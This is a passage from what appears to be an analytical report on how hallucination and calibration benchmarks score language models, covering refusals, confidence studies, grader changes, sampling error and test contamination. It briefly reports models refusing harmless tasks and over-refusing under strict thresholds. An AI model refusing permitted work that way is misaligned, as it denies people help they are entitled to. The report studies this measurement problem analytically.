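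The EBU hoped to repeat the study regularly. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still cited the October 2025 figures. When the broadcasters collected their answers, the free version of ChatGPT used GPT-4o and Gemini used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results apply to versions that users no longer get by default.

### Refusals on politically restricted subjects

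The broadcasters left refusals out of their error rates, which made little difference because the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. On other tests, refusals can change a model's score substantially. A refusal does not always mean that the model lacks the answer, since Chinese rules restrict what public chatbots may say about politics and developers elsewhere set their own limits. In the BBC's first round, 12 of the 13 refusals came from Gemini.

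Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and declines the other 10 because it is unsure. Its developer then blocks a subject that covers 20 of the questions it had answered, 14 correctly and 6 incorrectly.

| | Before the block | After the block |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 46 |
| Wrong | 30 | 24 |
| Declined | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong, of all questions | 30% | 24% |
| Wrong, of attempted questions | 33% | 34% |
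| Wrong, of questions without a correct answer | 75% | 44% |
| Net score | 30 | 22 |

The model is no better at recognising what it does not know, even though its hallucination rate by AA-Omniscience's formula falls from 75% to 44%. The rate over attempted questions hardly changes, because the block removed right and wrong answers in about the same proportion as the model gave them before. Accuracy and the net score both fall, so a reader who also checks those would at least notice that something else had changed.

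The effect of a content rule therefore depends on how a test counts refusals.

| Test | How a refusal counts | Effect of blocking a subject |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | As a question without a correct answer, but not as wrong | Usually lowers the rate |
| AA-Omniscience, net score | 0 points | Lowers the score if the model was right more often than wrong on the subject |
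| Chinese SimpleQA, accuracy | As not correct | Lowers the score if the model knew any of the answers |
| EBU study, significant issues | Left out | Changes the rate only if the subject is harder or easier than average |

DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 on Chinese SimpleQA, which DeepSeek attributed mainly to refusals after safety training. If R1 could otherwise have answered about as many questions as V3, it must have refused some that it could have answered. Safety training covers more than politics, so the drop does not measure political refusals alone.

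Political restrictions probably explain few refusals on AA-Omniscience, because most of its questions concern subjects such as medicine, software and business. They would matter more on a test about Chinese history or current affairs, which is also the kind of test that would show whether Chinese models do better on questions about their own country. A Chinese model could get a low hallucination rate on such a test because it avoided the most sensitive questions.

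Content rules can also affect calibration scores. A refused question usually has no answer to grade, so it is left out of the expected calibration error (ECE). If the model would have been overconfident on the restricted subject, its ECE improves even though its confidence on every other question has not changed.

Testers could try to separate refusals caused by a lack of knowledge from those caused by a restriction. They could grade "I don't know" and "I can't discuss this" separately, although a model may give the same stock reply in both cases. They could ask for a confidence figure before the answer, as Kale did, since a model that gives 90% and then refuses is probably following a rule. With an open-weight model, they could compare the developer's own chat service with a copy run elsewhere. If only the chat service refuses, the cause is probably a filter outside the model. They could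 also ask about a global fact in both Chinese and English. If the model refuses in only one language but answers similar questions equally well in both, the refusal probably doesn't come from a gap in knowledge.

None of these methods would detect a model that repeats an official position instead of refusing to answer. The grade for such a reply depends on the reference answer. A grader using state media might mark it correct, while one using foreign newspapers might mark it as a hallucination.

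## How well stated confidence matches accuracy across models and tasks

Kale tested only two models. In a study published in May 2026, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI on more kinds of question. Every model got the same six sets of questions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are better evidence of how calibration varies with the task than of how well today's models are calibrated.

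### Eleven models on six sets of questions

All the questions are in English. The sets are:

- SciQ, 995 multiple-choice science questions
- SAT-EN, 173 reading questions from a US college entrance exam
- BoolQ, 2,503 true-or-false trivia questions
- LSAT-AR, 86 logic puzzles from the US law school admission test
- HaluEval, 1,790 ready-made answers to questions, about half of them false
- LifeEval, 751 questions about how long a person will live.

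On multiple-choice questions, each model wrote up to 100 words of reasoning, chose an answer and gave a probability for every option. Its confidence was the probability it gave to the option it chose. On BoolQ and LifeEval, it gave a single probability. On HaluEval, the prompt supplied an answer, presented it as the model's own earlier one, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct.

Overall, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. The table shows the overconfidence gap in percentage points. Negative numbers mean underconfidence. The last column gives each question set equal weight.

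| Model | SciQ | SAT-EN | BoolQ | LifeEval | HaluEval | LSAT-AR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −15 | −22 | −3 | 0 | 2 | −15 | −9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | −6 | 14 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −4 | −7 | 11 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3 | −10 | 15 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −11 | −22 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 29 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | −5 | −14 | 12 | −1 | 8 | 39 | 7 |
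| Claude Sonnet 4 | −5 | −16 | 8 | −4 | 44 | 26 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | −5 | −14 | 8 | 5 | 24 | 50 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | −10 | −21 | 12 | 27 | 37 | 38 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1 | −6 | 12 | 19 | 12 | 51 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 | 17 | 11 | 19 | 55 | 18 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro averages only 3 points, but it was 14 points overconfident on BoolQ and 6 points underconfident on SAT-EN.

o3, DeepSeek-R1 and the two Gemini models solved more than 95% of the logic puzzles and were at most 4 percentage points overconfident. The other seven models solved between 29% and 45% and were 26 to 55 points overconfident. Accuracy on 86 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is too small to explain those gaps.

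Claude Sonnet 4 gave the HaluEval answers an average confidence of 96%, although only 52% of them were true. The prompt presented the answers as the model's own, which may have raised its confidence. The other reasoning models received the same prompt, and their average confidence was between 54% and 61%.

### LifeEval: a test with a known probability

An ordinary answer is either right or wrong, so it cannot show on its own whether 35% confidence in it was reasonable. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval so that each answer has a known probability of being right. One item describes an American man who has lived at least 25 years. The model estimates his age at death and states how confident it is that the estimate is within five years of the true age.

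Suppose the model guesses 78 and states 35%. It is right if the man dies at any age from 73 to 83. US government life tables give the probability of that:

p = Σᵢ Sᵢ · qᵢ, for every age i from 73 to 83

Sᵢ is the chance that a man who reaches 25 also reaches age i, and qᵢ is the chance that a man who reaches age i dies at that age. If the sum were 30%, the model would be overconfident by 5 points on this item.

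An answer counts as correct if it is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the true age, so the difficulty changes while the subject stays the same. With a one-year margin, the models averaged 34.2% confidence but only 9.6% accuracy. With a 20-year margin, they averaged 80.5% confidence and 92.0% accuracy.

The best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time on average, and the models came close, at 48% to 55%. Differences in their calibration error therefore come almost entirely from the confidence they stated. The table compares the reasoning models with those Michael and colleagues classed as chat models. The slope shows how much overconfidence rises with difficulty. At a slope of 0, confidence falls as much as the chance of being right does, and at a slope of 1 it barely changes with difficulty.

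| Developer | Chat model | ECE | Slope | Reasoning model | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 3 | 0.267 | 1.00 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.040 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.124 | 0.78 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.098 | 0.19 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.085 | 0.60 | o3 | 0.029 | 0.19 |

Some models may have done well because they had memorised the life tables. Using a model as a judge, Michael and colleagues found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was also well calibrated, but they found such use in only one of its 751 answers, so memorisation cannot explain the whole advantage of the reasoning models.

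### Why hard questions produce overconfidence

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Part of it follows from the limits of the confidence scale. A model that gets every question right cannot state more than 100% confidence, so any error in its confidence must be underconfidence. Similarly, any error must be overconfidence if the model gets every question wrong, because it cannot state less than 0%.

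Uncertainty about difficulty can also produce the effect, even in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. If it classifies a question's difficulty correctly only three times in four, it gets 75% of the questions it classifies as easy right and 45% of those it classifies as hard, and it states those figures as its confidence.

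| Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 67.5% | 90% | −22.5 points |
| Hard | 52.5% | 30% | 22.5 points |
| All | 60% | 60% | 0 |

This model would look badly overconfident if it were tested only on the hard questions. The 9-point gap that Michael and colleagues found across their question sets also depends on how many of the questions were hard.

Chance adds to the effect when researchers use a model's own accuracy to decide which questions are hard. If a model scores low on a set of questions through bad luck, the set looks harder and the model looks more overconfident.

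These explanations account for much less of the pattern on LifeEval. Each question states the allowed distance, so the model doesn't have to guess which questions are hard, and difficulty comes from the life tables, not the model's results. The chat models still had an average slope of 0.73, compared with 0.17 for the reasoning models. Most of the chat models' overconfidence on hard items therefore comes from not lowering their confidence enough, which the reasoning models' results show is avoidable.

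Newer models can still be very overconfident on extremely hard tasks. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports on a leading model's attempts at open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 conjectures at 62% on average, but solved only nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

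The model's confidence was still useful for choosing problems. It solved six of the 26 conjectures for which it stated at least 70% confidence, and three of the other 61. A mathematician with limited computing time could have started with those 26 and found two-thirds of the solutions.

### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known calibration scores for leading models come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert questions. The US research group Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*. For each question, the model gives an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, and OpenAI's o3-mini grades the answer. The published score is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, in percentage points.

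| Model, *Nature* paper | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |

The exam's developers rejected candidate questions that leading models of the time could answer, which inflates the calibration errors of the earliest models. Suppose one of those models answered 1,000 candidate questions with 90% confidence and got 900 right, which is perfect calibration. The developers could keep only the 100 questions it got wrong, and on those the model would have 90% confidence and 0% accuracy.

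A model that states nearly the same confidence every time also has a high calibration error on a hard exam. If it always states 90%, all its answers fall into one bin, and the error is the difference between 90% and its accuracy.

| Accuracy | Error at a constant 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 85 |
| 45% | 45 |
| 80% | 10 |
| 97% | 7 |

The error falls from 85 to 10 as accuracy rises, although the model is no better at identifying its mistakes. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports almost this pattern in o1. On GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems, o1 was 100% confident and 96.4% accurate, with an error of 4. On HLE its confidence was still 93%, but its accuracy was 8.0% and its error 83.

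A lower calibration error may not mean that a model's confidence is a better guide to which answers are right. OpenAI's o3 had an error of 34 on HLE, far below o1's. But when Han and colleagues replaced o3's confidence with random numbers, the error was about the same, at 36. The model spread its confidence over the whole scale, and its more confident answers were not noticeably more accurate. On GSM8K, where o3 got 96.7% right, this spread produced an error of 24. Asking o3 to explain its confidence reduced that error to 9 without changing its accuracy.

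For the four OpenAI models that Han and colleagues tested, accuracy plus calibration error came within three points of average confidence. The last column of the next table uses that sum to roughly estimate more recent models' average confidence. The accuracy and calibration error figures come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which has an update note from September 2026.

| Model | Developer, country | Accuracy | RMS error | Approximate average confidence |
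|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google, United States | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI, United States | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Muse Spark | Meta, United States | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic, United States | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, China | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | Z.ai, China | 8.3% | 79 | 87% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Mistral, France | 4.5% | 77 | 82% |
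| Nova Pro | Amazon, United States | 4.4% | 80 | 84% |

Accuracy in this table varies by 42 points, but estimated confidence varies by about 16. The Chinese and French models have larger calibration errors than the leading American ones mainly because they get fewer answers right, since their estimated confidence is no higher.

Accuracy does not explain every difference. Another model on the leaderboard has an accuracy of 46.5%, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, but an error of only 20, so it must state much lower confidence on average. The leaderboard does not report AUROC, so it does not show how informative that confidence is.

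Faulty questions also raise the measured calibration error. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as correct, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. On the checked version, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average. If a model always stated 90% confidence, this gain would lower its calibration error by the same amount. On questions where the original problem or answer was wrong, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points, so some answers that had seemed overconfident were correct.

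Newer models will have smaller calibration errors on this exam simply because they answer more questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% right on HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions released in September 2026. If it stated 90% confidence on every question, its calibration error there would be about 10 percentage points.

### The task often matters more than the model

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the task and the model each contribute to overconfidence. The study, run in October 2026, tested five decision models, which choose between fixed labels and return a probability for each instead of writing text. The models judged 9,852 items from six datasets for five kinds of hallucination, such as factual errors and departures from a source.

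The dataset accounted for 58% of the variance in the overconfidence gap and the model for 15%. The remaining 27% presumably reflects particular combinations of dataset and model. The average gap was 14 points when the models checked whether a text followed instructions, and 7 points when they checked it against a source. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had a gap of 31 points on the second task.

A similar calculation for the 66 gaps in the first table above gives shares of about 53% for the question set, 16% for the model and 30% for particular combinations of the two. This closely matches the earlier result, even though one study tested specialised judges and the other general assistants. The shares depend on which models and tasks researchers include. Adding more very easy or very hard tasks, for example, would increase the task's share.

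In an August 2026 study of product and film recommendations, the task even determined the direction of the error. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, tested Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each of about 300 users, each model had to recommend ten items from a catalogue it had not seen. Items not in the catalogue counted as hallucinations.

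| Catalogue | Recommended items in the catalogue | Underconfident models | Overconfident models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 97–99% | 4 | 0 |
| Yelp (local businesses) | 61–88% | 3 | 1 |
| Amazon (toys) | 39–51% | 0 | 4 |

Average stated confidence was between 67% and 86% for every combination of model and catalogue. It varied more between models than between catalogues, with Claude averaging 73% and Mistral 85%. Whether a model was overconfident or underconfident depended mainly on the catalogue.

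Discarding the recommendations with the lowest stated confidence also barely reduced the hallucination rate. Ravikumar tried four cutoffs, and the rate never fell by more than 1.65 points.

Ravikumar suspects that the models rated how good each recommendation was instead of how likely it was to be in the catalogue. Asking more directly about the catalogue raised Llama's confidence on Yelp from 75% to 86% but lowered Claude's from 67% to 53%. It also changed which businesses the models recommended. The results therefore show that a general request for confidence works poorly here, but they do not show that the models lack any sense of what the catalogue contains.

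### Is any developer consistently better calibrated?

No developer's models are consistently better calibrated in these studies. LifeEval comes closest to a fair comparison, because all the models faced the same difficulty and had similar accuracy. The reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI had calibration errors between 0.025 and 0.063, a spread of 0.038. Calibration error differed more between chat and reasoning models from the same developer, by 0.056 for OpenAI and 0.227 for Anthropic.

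On HLE, OpenAI's models are better calibrated than Google's at similar accuracy. In 2025, o3 had a calibration error of 34 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72, although both got about a fifth of the questions right. In 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had an error of 38 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 51. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was better calibrated than o3 on the easier sets used by Michael and colleagues. Both models scored at least 96% on SciQ, SAT-EN and LSAT-AR, where o3's ECE ranged from 0.15 to 0.22 and Gemini's from 0.01 to 0.07. o3 stated lower confidence than Gemini, which reduced its calibration error on HLE but increased it on the easier sets.

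Models from different developers may differ more reliably in their usual level of confidence. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) asked models to mark 153 student assignments and say how confident they were in each mark. Average confidence was 60% for Claude, 77% for GPT and 88% for Gemini, and each model's confidence varied little between assignments. Higher confidence did not go with more accurate marks for any of the models, and for GPT and Gemini it went with slightly larger errors. These usual levels do not hold for every task, since Claude Sonnet 4 was 96% confident in the ready-made answers on HaluEval.

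Anthropic's recent models did well in two comparisons, though these are too few to establish a general advantage. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score of 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), at 0.103, though Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate. A human tester scored 0.105 despite answering only 70.5% of the questions correctly. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence. In Kale's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower calibration error than GPT-5.4 on trivia.

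Models from different developers also still often give wrong answers with high confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions that required finding evidence. The models gave 167 wrong answers, 120 of them with confidence above 80% and only 15 with confidence below 50%.

The ranking can also depend on how researchers measure confidence. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 20 open-weight models on science and mathematics questions. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models kept fairly well-calibrated token probabilities, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all the probability on one option. But when the models stated their confidence in words, gpt-oss did better than most on the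 hardest questions. Müller and colleagues suspect that the developers' training methods explain the differences in token probabilities, but could not examine those methods.

A better comparison between developers would use many tasks and group the questions by a difficulty measure independent of the models being compared. It would report both the overconfidence gap and AUROC at each difficulty level. A model that always states the same low confidence would then do well on the gap only for hard questions, and its AUROC would be 0.5 at every level.

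### A wider definition of miscalibration

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues argued that calibration should cover much more than confidence in answers. They described four kinds of miscalibration and asked, for each, what distribution of outputs the model produces and what distribution it should produce.

| Kind | Example | What the model should match |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | GPT-4o may pick 7 over 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10 | The distribution in the request |
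| Semantic | A model confidently miscounts the Rs in "strawberry" | Whether the answer is correct |
| Distributional | Stories about Black characters repeat the same few slang words | The range of valid outputs |
| Metacognitive | A model spends about 1,000 tokens working out 2 + 3 | Its real ability, or the benefit of more reasoning |

Hu and colleagues describe web search for hallucination and more random sampling for repetitive writing as patches, though critics could reply that these are separate problems with separate solutions. Web search supplies missing facts but does not teach a model to recognise what it doesn't know. More random sampling makes stories more varied, but it also varies answers to questions that have only one correct answer.

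They also reject the idea that calibration improves automatically as models become more capable. They cite a study of models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, in which larger models accumulated errors in generated text at about the same rate as smaller ones. That finding is about generated text, so it does not show whether stated confidence becomes more accurate. The reasoning models' results on LifeEval suggest that it can, at least on some tasks.

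The wider definition works well when there is an agreed target. For example, a fair choice among ten numbers should produce each one 10% of the time, so researchers can measure how far a model departs from that. The definition also exposes a possible weakness in a common way of measuring confidence, which is to check how often a model's repeated answers agree. Hu and colleagues report that a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat that figure but fail to produce heads at that rate. If samples do not reflect the probabilities a model can state, agreement among them might be a poor guide to its confidence. This does not seem to be a serious problem on science questions, where Müller and colleagues tested four methods and found that only agreement among repeated answers was well calibrated.

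The definition is less useful when people disagree about the target. For example, testers cannot determine how varied a set of stories should be by counting real events. They could use human writing as the reference, but someone who wants fewer clichés than human writing contains would choose a different one. The measured miscalibration would depend on the choice of reference as well as on the model.

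A poor decision can be mistaken for a poor estimate. Suppose a model correctly estimates that a type of request has a 2% chance of causing harm, and its developer has trained it to refuse anything above 1%. If users find that it refuses far too often, the remedy is to raise the threshold. Better calibration would not help, because the estimate is already correct.

It is also unclear whether the four kinds share a cause. Post-training can both distort token probabilities and make writing less varied, which is some evidence for a connection. Hu and colleagues call their framework diagnostic and say they do not claim a single cause, but they also describe models' inability to represent their own uncertainty as the root of all four. Researchers could test this directly by training a model to state its confidence accurately and then checking whether its random numbers, stories and decisions to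 use tools also improved.

Hu and colleagues' most practical proposal, which does not depend on the wider definition, is that developers publish a calibration measure such as ECE or the Brier score alongside accuracy on every benchmark. OpenAI published calibration curves for GPT-4 in 2023, but Hu and colleagues found no major model release since then that explicitly evaluated calibration.

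## Why published rates change when the model has not

Hu and colleagues propose that developers publish a calibration measure with every benchmark, which would let readers follow a model family from year to year. Such a trend means little unless the test stays the same, and developers often revise popular tests. Vectara replaced the articles in its test in late 2025, and HalluHard's developers changed their questions and grader in 2026. AA-Omniscience went through three graders and two question sets in its first year. During that time, one model's published hallucination rate rose by about 12 points on the same questions.

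### Three graders and two question sets

Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience on 16 November 2025. Its first grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. After Google deprecated that model, Artificial Analysis switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in the first half of 2026. It switched again on 6 August, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Version 1.1 followed in late October with the same grader and half as many questions.

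The next table gives the leading results on five dates. The April and September figures come from leaderboards by Jackson and colleagues, and the August and December ones from Artificial Analysis.

| Date | Version and grader | Highest net score | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
| April 2026 | 1, a Gemini Flash model | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | Grok 4.20, 17% |
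| August 2026 | 1, GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Fable 5, 43 | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| September 2026 | 1, GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra (high), 44 | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| December 2026 | 1.1, GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Fable 5.2 (max), 67 | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium), 4% |

The lowest rate rose from 1% to 4% between September and December, but this does not mean that models became less cautious. MiniCPM5-1B is no longer among the three lowest, although a rate below 8% would have put it there. Either its rate rose on the new questions or, more likely, Artificial Analysis did not test it again. When a leaderboard drops old models, its best, worst and average rates can change without any new answers.

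The launch post by Jackson and colleagues gives Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate as 28% in one paragraph and 26% in another. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the same 6,000 questions rose from 54% in late 2025 to 56% in April 2026. The new grader could explain the rise, but the figures are rounded, so the actual rise may be as small as one point, which a repeat run could produce by chance.

### A new grader and Claude Opus 5

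Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came out shortly before the August change of grader. Its hallucination rate was then 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Later in August, Artificial Analysis listed the model with an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37. The difference between those scores means that it answered 24% of all questions wrongly. Dividing that by the 39% it did not answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 62%. Because the published scores are whole numbers, the true rate could be between 58% and 65%.

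Most of this rise probably came from the new grader. The questions were the same, and the net score varies by less than a point between repeat runs. Effort level is an unlikely cause, since Opus 5 had almost the same rate at the next setting down (63%, calculated from an accuracy of 60% and a net score of 35). If the model's accuracy was also 61% at launch, the new grader marked about 270 more of the 6,000 answers wrong. The old grader would have marked those answers as partly correct or not attempted.

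The grader change did not lower every score: Claude Fable 5's net score rose from 40 in June to 43 in August. A grader that was only stricter would have lowered it, so the new grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, must differ from its predecessor in other ways too. No single correction could convert every model's old score into a new one.

Artificial Analysis described the effect of the August update as small, with most models' Intelligence Index scores changing by less than a point. Hallucination rates could still have changed a lot, because they made up only 4% of the index at the time. A 12-point rise in a model's hallucination rate would lower its index score by about half a point. The update also changed the graders of two other tests and the tasks of a third, and Opus 5's index score rose from 61 to 63.

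Mixing figures from before and after the change can distort a comparison. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter item from around the launch, reported a 50% hallucination rate for Opus 5, 14 points higher than an earlier Opus model's. Comparing the earlier model's old figure with Opus 5's new one would give a gap of about 26 points.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measure a grader effect more cleanly in *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google benchmark of simple tasks. They had Claude Fable 5.2 and then Gemini 4 Carbon examine the same 1,492 cases in which a model had failed a prompt. One question was whether the wrong answer expressed doubt or offered alternatives.

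| Developer of the tested model | Hedged, according to Fable 5.2 | Hedged, according to Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 39% | 26% |
| Google | 14% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 7% | 6% |

Both graders put the developers in the same order, but the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI was 32 points with one and 20 with the other. Grading hedged answers is also a problem on AA-Omniscience, where a hedged guess can count as "not attempted". A new grader that classified hedged guesses differently would mostly change the rates of models that hedge often.

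### New questions and Gemini 4 Argon

Version 1.1 left out saturated questions, which nearly every model answered correctly. Removing them lowers accuracy and the net score but does not directly affect the hallucination rate, which excludes correct answers. In the invented example below, a tester removes 1,500 questions that a model had answered correctly.

| | All 6,000 questions | Without 1,500 saturated questions |
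|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,600 | 2,100 |
| Wrong | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Declined | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 47% |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 50% |
| Net score | 40 | 20 |

The net score halves even though the remaining answers are unchanged. According to Artificial Analysis, most models lost points in the switch to version 1.1, yet Fable 5.2's net score of 67 is well above the 43 that Fable 5.1 got on the original questions. The rise therefore probably reflects a better model, though the size of the improvement is uncertain.

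Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate reportedly fell from 15.1% on the original questions to 4.3% on version 1.1. A change of grader is an unlikely cause, because GPT-5.6 Luna was already the grader when Google released Argon in September. The drop is far too large to be chance, and removing saturated questions would not have caused it. The remaining explanations are the corrected questions, the new questions and a possible difference in how the model was run.

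When a question's reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is counted as hallucinating. Correcting such errors can therefore lower the rate, but it probably explains only part of the drop from 15.1% to 4.3%. With 3,000 questions and an accuracy of 48.3%, a rate of 4.3% means about 67 wrong answers. For the rate to rise to 15.1%, faulty reference answers would have to cause about 200 of the correct answers to be marked wrong. That is almost 7% of the test, more than twice the share of SimpleQA questions thought to have wrong reference answers.

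The new questions may also cover subjects on which Argon declines more often. A difference in effort level could contribute too, as it seems to for Gemini 4 Carbon. All but a point or two of Argon's 10.8-point drop therefore comes from the questions and the settings together, but the published totals don't show how much each contributed. Results on the questions left unchanged between versions would show how much of the drop comes from the new and corrected ones.

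### Sampling error

A test with different questions would give a somewhat different rate even if they were equally hard. For a hallucination rate r over m questions without a correct answer, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 · √( r · (1 − r) / m )

At an accuracy of 48.3% on 3,000 questions, m is about 1,550. A rate of 4.3% then has a margin of 1.0 point, so the interval runs from 3.3% to 5.3%. Another model with the same accuracy and a rate of 4.2% would have given about 65 wrong answers instead of 67. Chance could easily explain a difference that small, and would become an unlikely explanation only if the gap reached about 1.4 points. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort just ahead of Argon, but both have a rate of 4%, so the order doesn't show that either model hallucinates less.

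The margin of error depends on the number of questions a model does not answer correctly, so it grows as models become more accurate. Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort has an accuracy of 79%, which leaves only 630 questions it did not answer correctly. Its hallucination rate of about 57% therefore has a margin of nearly 4 points, plus the uncertainty from rounding. Halving the question set also widened every margin by about 40%.

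Rerunning the same questions involves a different, smaller uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues found a standard deviation across repeat runs that was probably below half a point of net score on 6,000 questions, which would be about 0.7 points on 3,000. At that upper limit, two runs of the same model could easily differ by up to 2 points. Fable 5.2's net scores of 67 and 65 at its two highest settings are therefore barely distinguishable on these questions, and scores of 65 and 64 are indistinguishable.

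### Settings, fallbacks and model names

A leaderboard usually lists a model's name and effort level, but the effect of effort varies too much between models for a single correction to work for all of them. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models at high and low effort and measured how reliably each solved groups of related tasks. At low effort, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6 Astra lost at most 2.5 points, while Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol lost between 18 and 20. The effect also depends on the task. Gemini 4 Carbon lost 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but only 3 on tasks that involved interpreting images.

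Published rates can also change when the fallback models behind some of Anthropic's results change. Artificial Analysis identifies the fallback for Fable 5 as Claude Opus 4.8, but labels the fallbacks for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 only as "default fallback". If a fallback answered 8% of the questions and a new one raised accuracy on them from 50% to 60%, overall accuracy would rise by 0.8 percentage points, even though the main model and the label had stayed the same.

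Safety filters can also change a score. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the attempts in *Humanity's First Exam*, although the tasks were harmless. It scored 63.0% on the strictest measure, and would have scored 67.4% if those refusals had counted as correct. A developer could gain or lose several points on such a test by adjusting a filter.

The opposite problem occurs when a model changes but its name does not. Google deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026 and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Kelly and colleagues noticed and left the older model out of their results. A tester who missed the redirect would have published the newer model's score under the older model's name. Consumer chatbots are harder to track, since the developer can change the model, its instructions and its search tool without changing the product's name.

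Developers might also train on a test's public questions. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly, answers 20% wrongly and declines 20%, and then learns the answers to the tenth of the test that is public. If those questions are typical of the test, its accuracy rises to 64%, and its wrong answers and refusals each fall to 18%. Its net score rises from 40 to 46, but its hallucination rate stays at 50%. Leaked questions are therefore easier to detect from accuracy than from the hallucination rate.

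At the launch of AA-Omniscience version 1.1, models scored almost the same on the public and private questions. Developers had hardly had time to train on the new public questions, so this result shows only that the two sets were equally hard at the start. To detect training on the public questions, Artificial Analysis would have to repeat the comparison with models released later.

### Asking the same question again

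A model can also give different answers to the same question because it chooses tokens partly at random. *Humanity's First Exam* measures this variation on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. It tests general reliability, and many of its tasks require no factual knowledge. Kelly and colleagues ran each of the 544 prompts six times. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related tasks.

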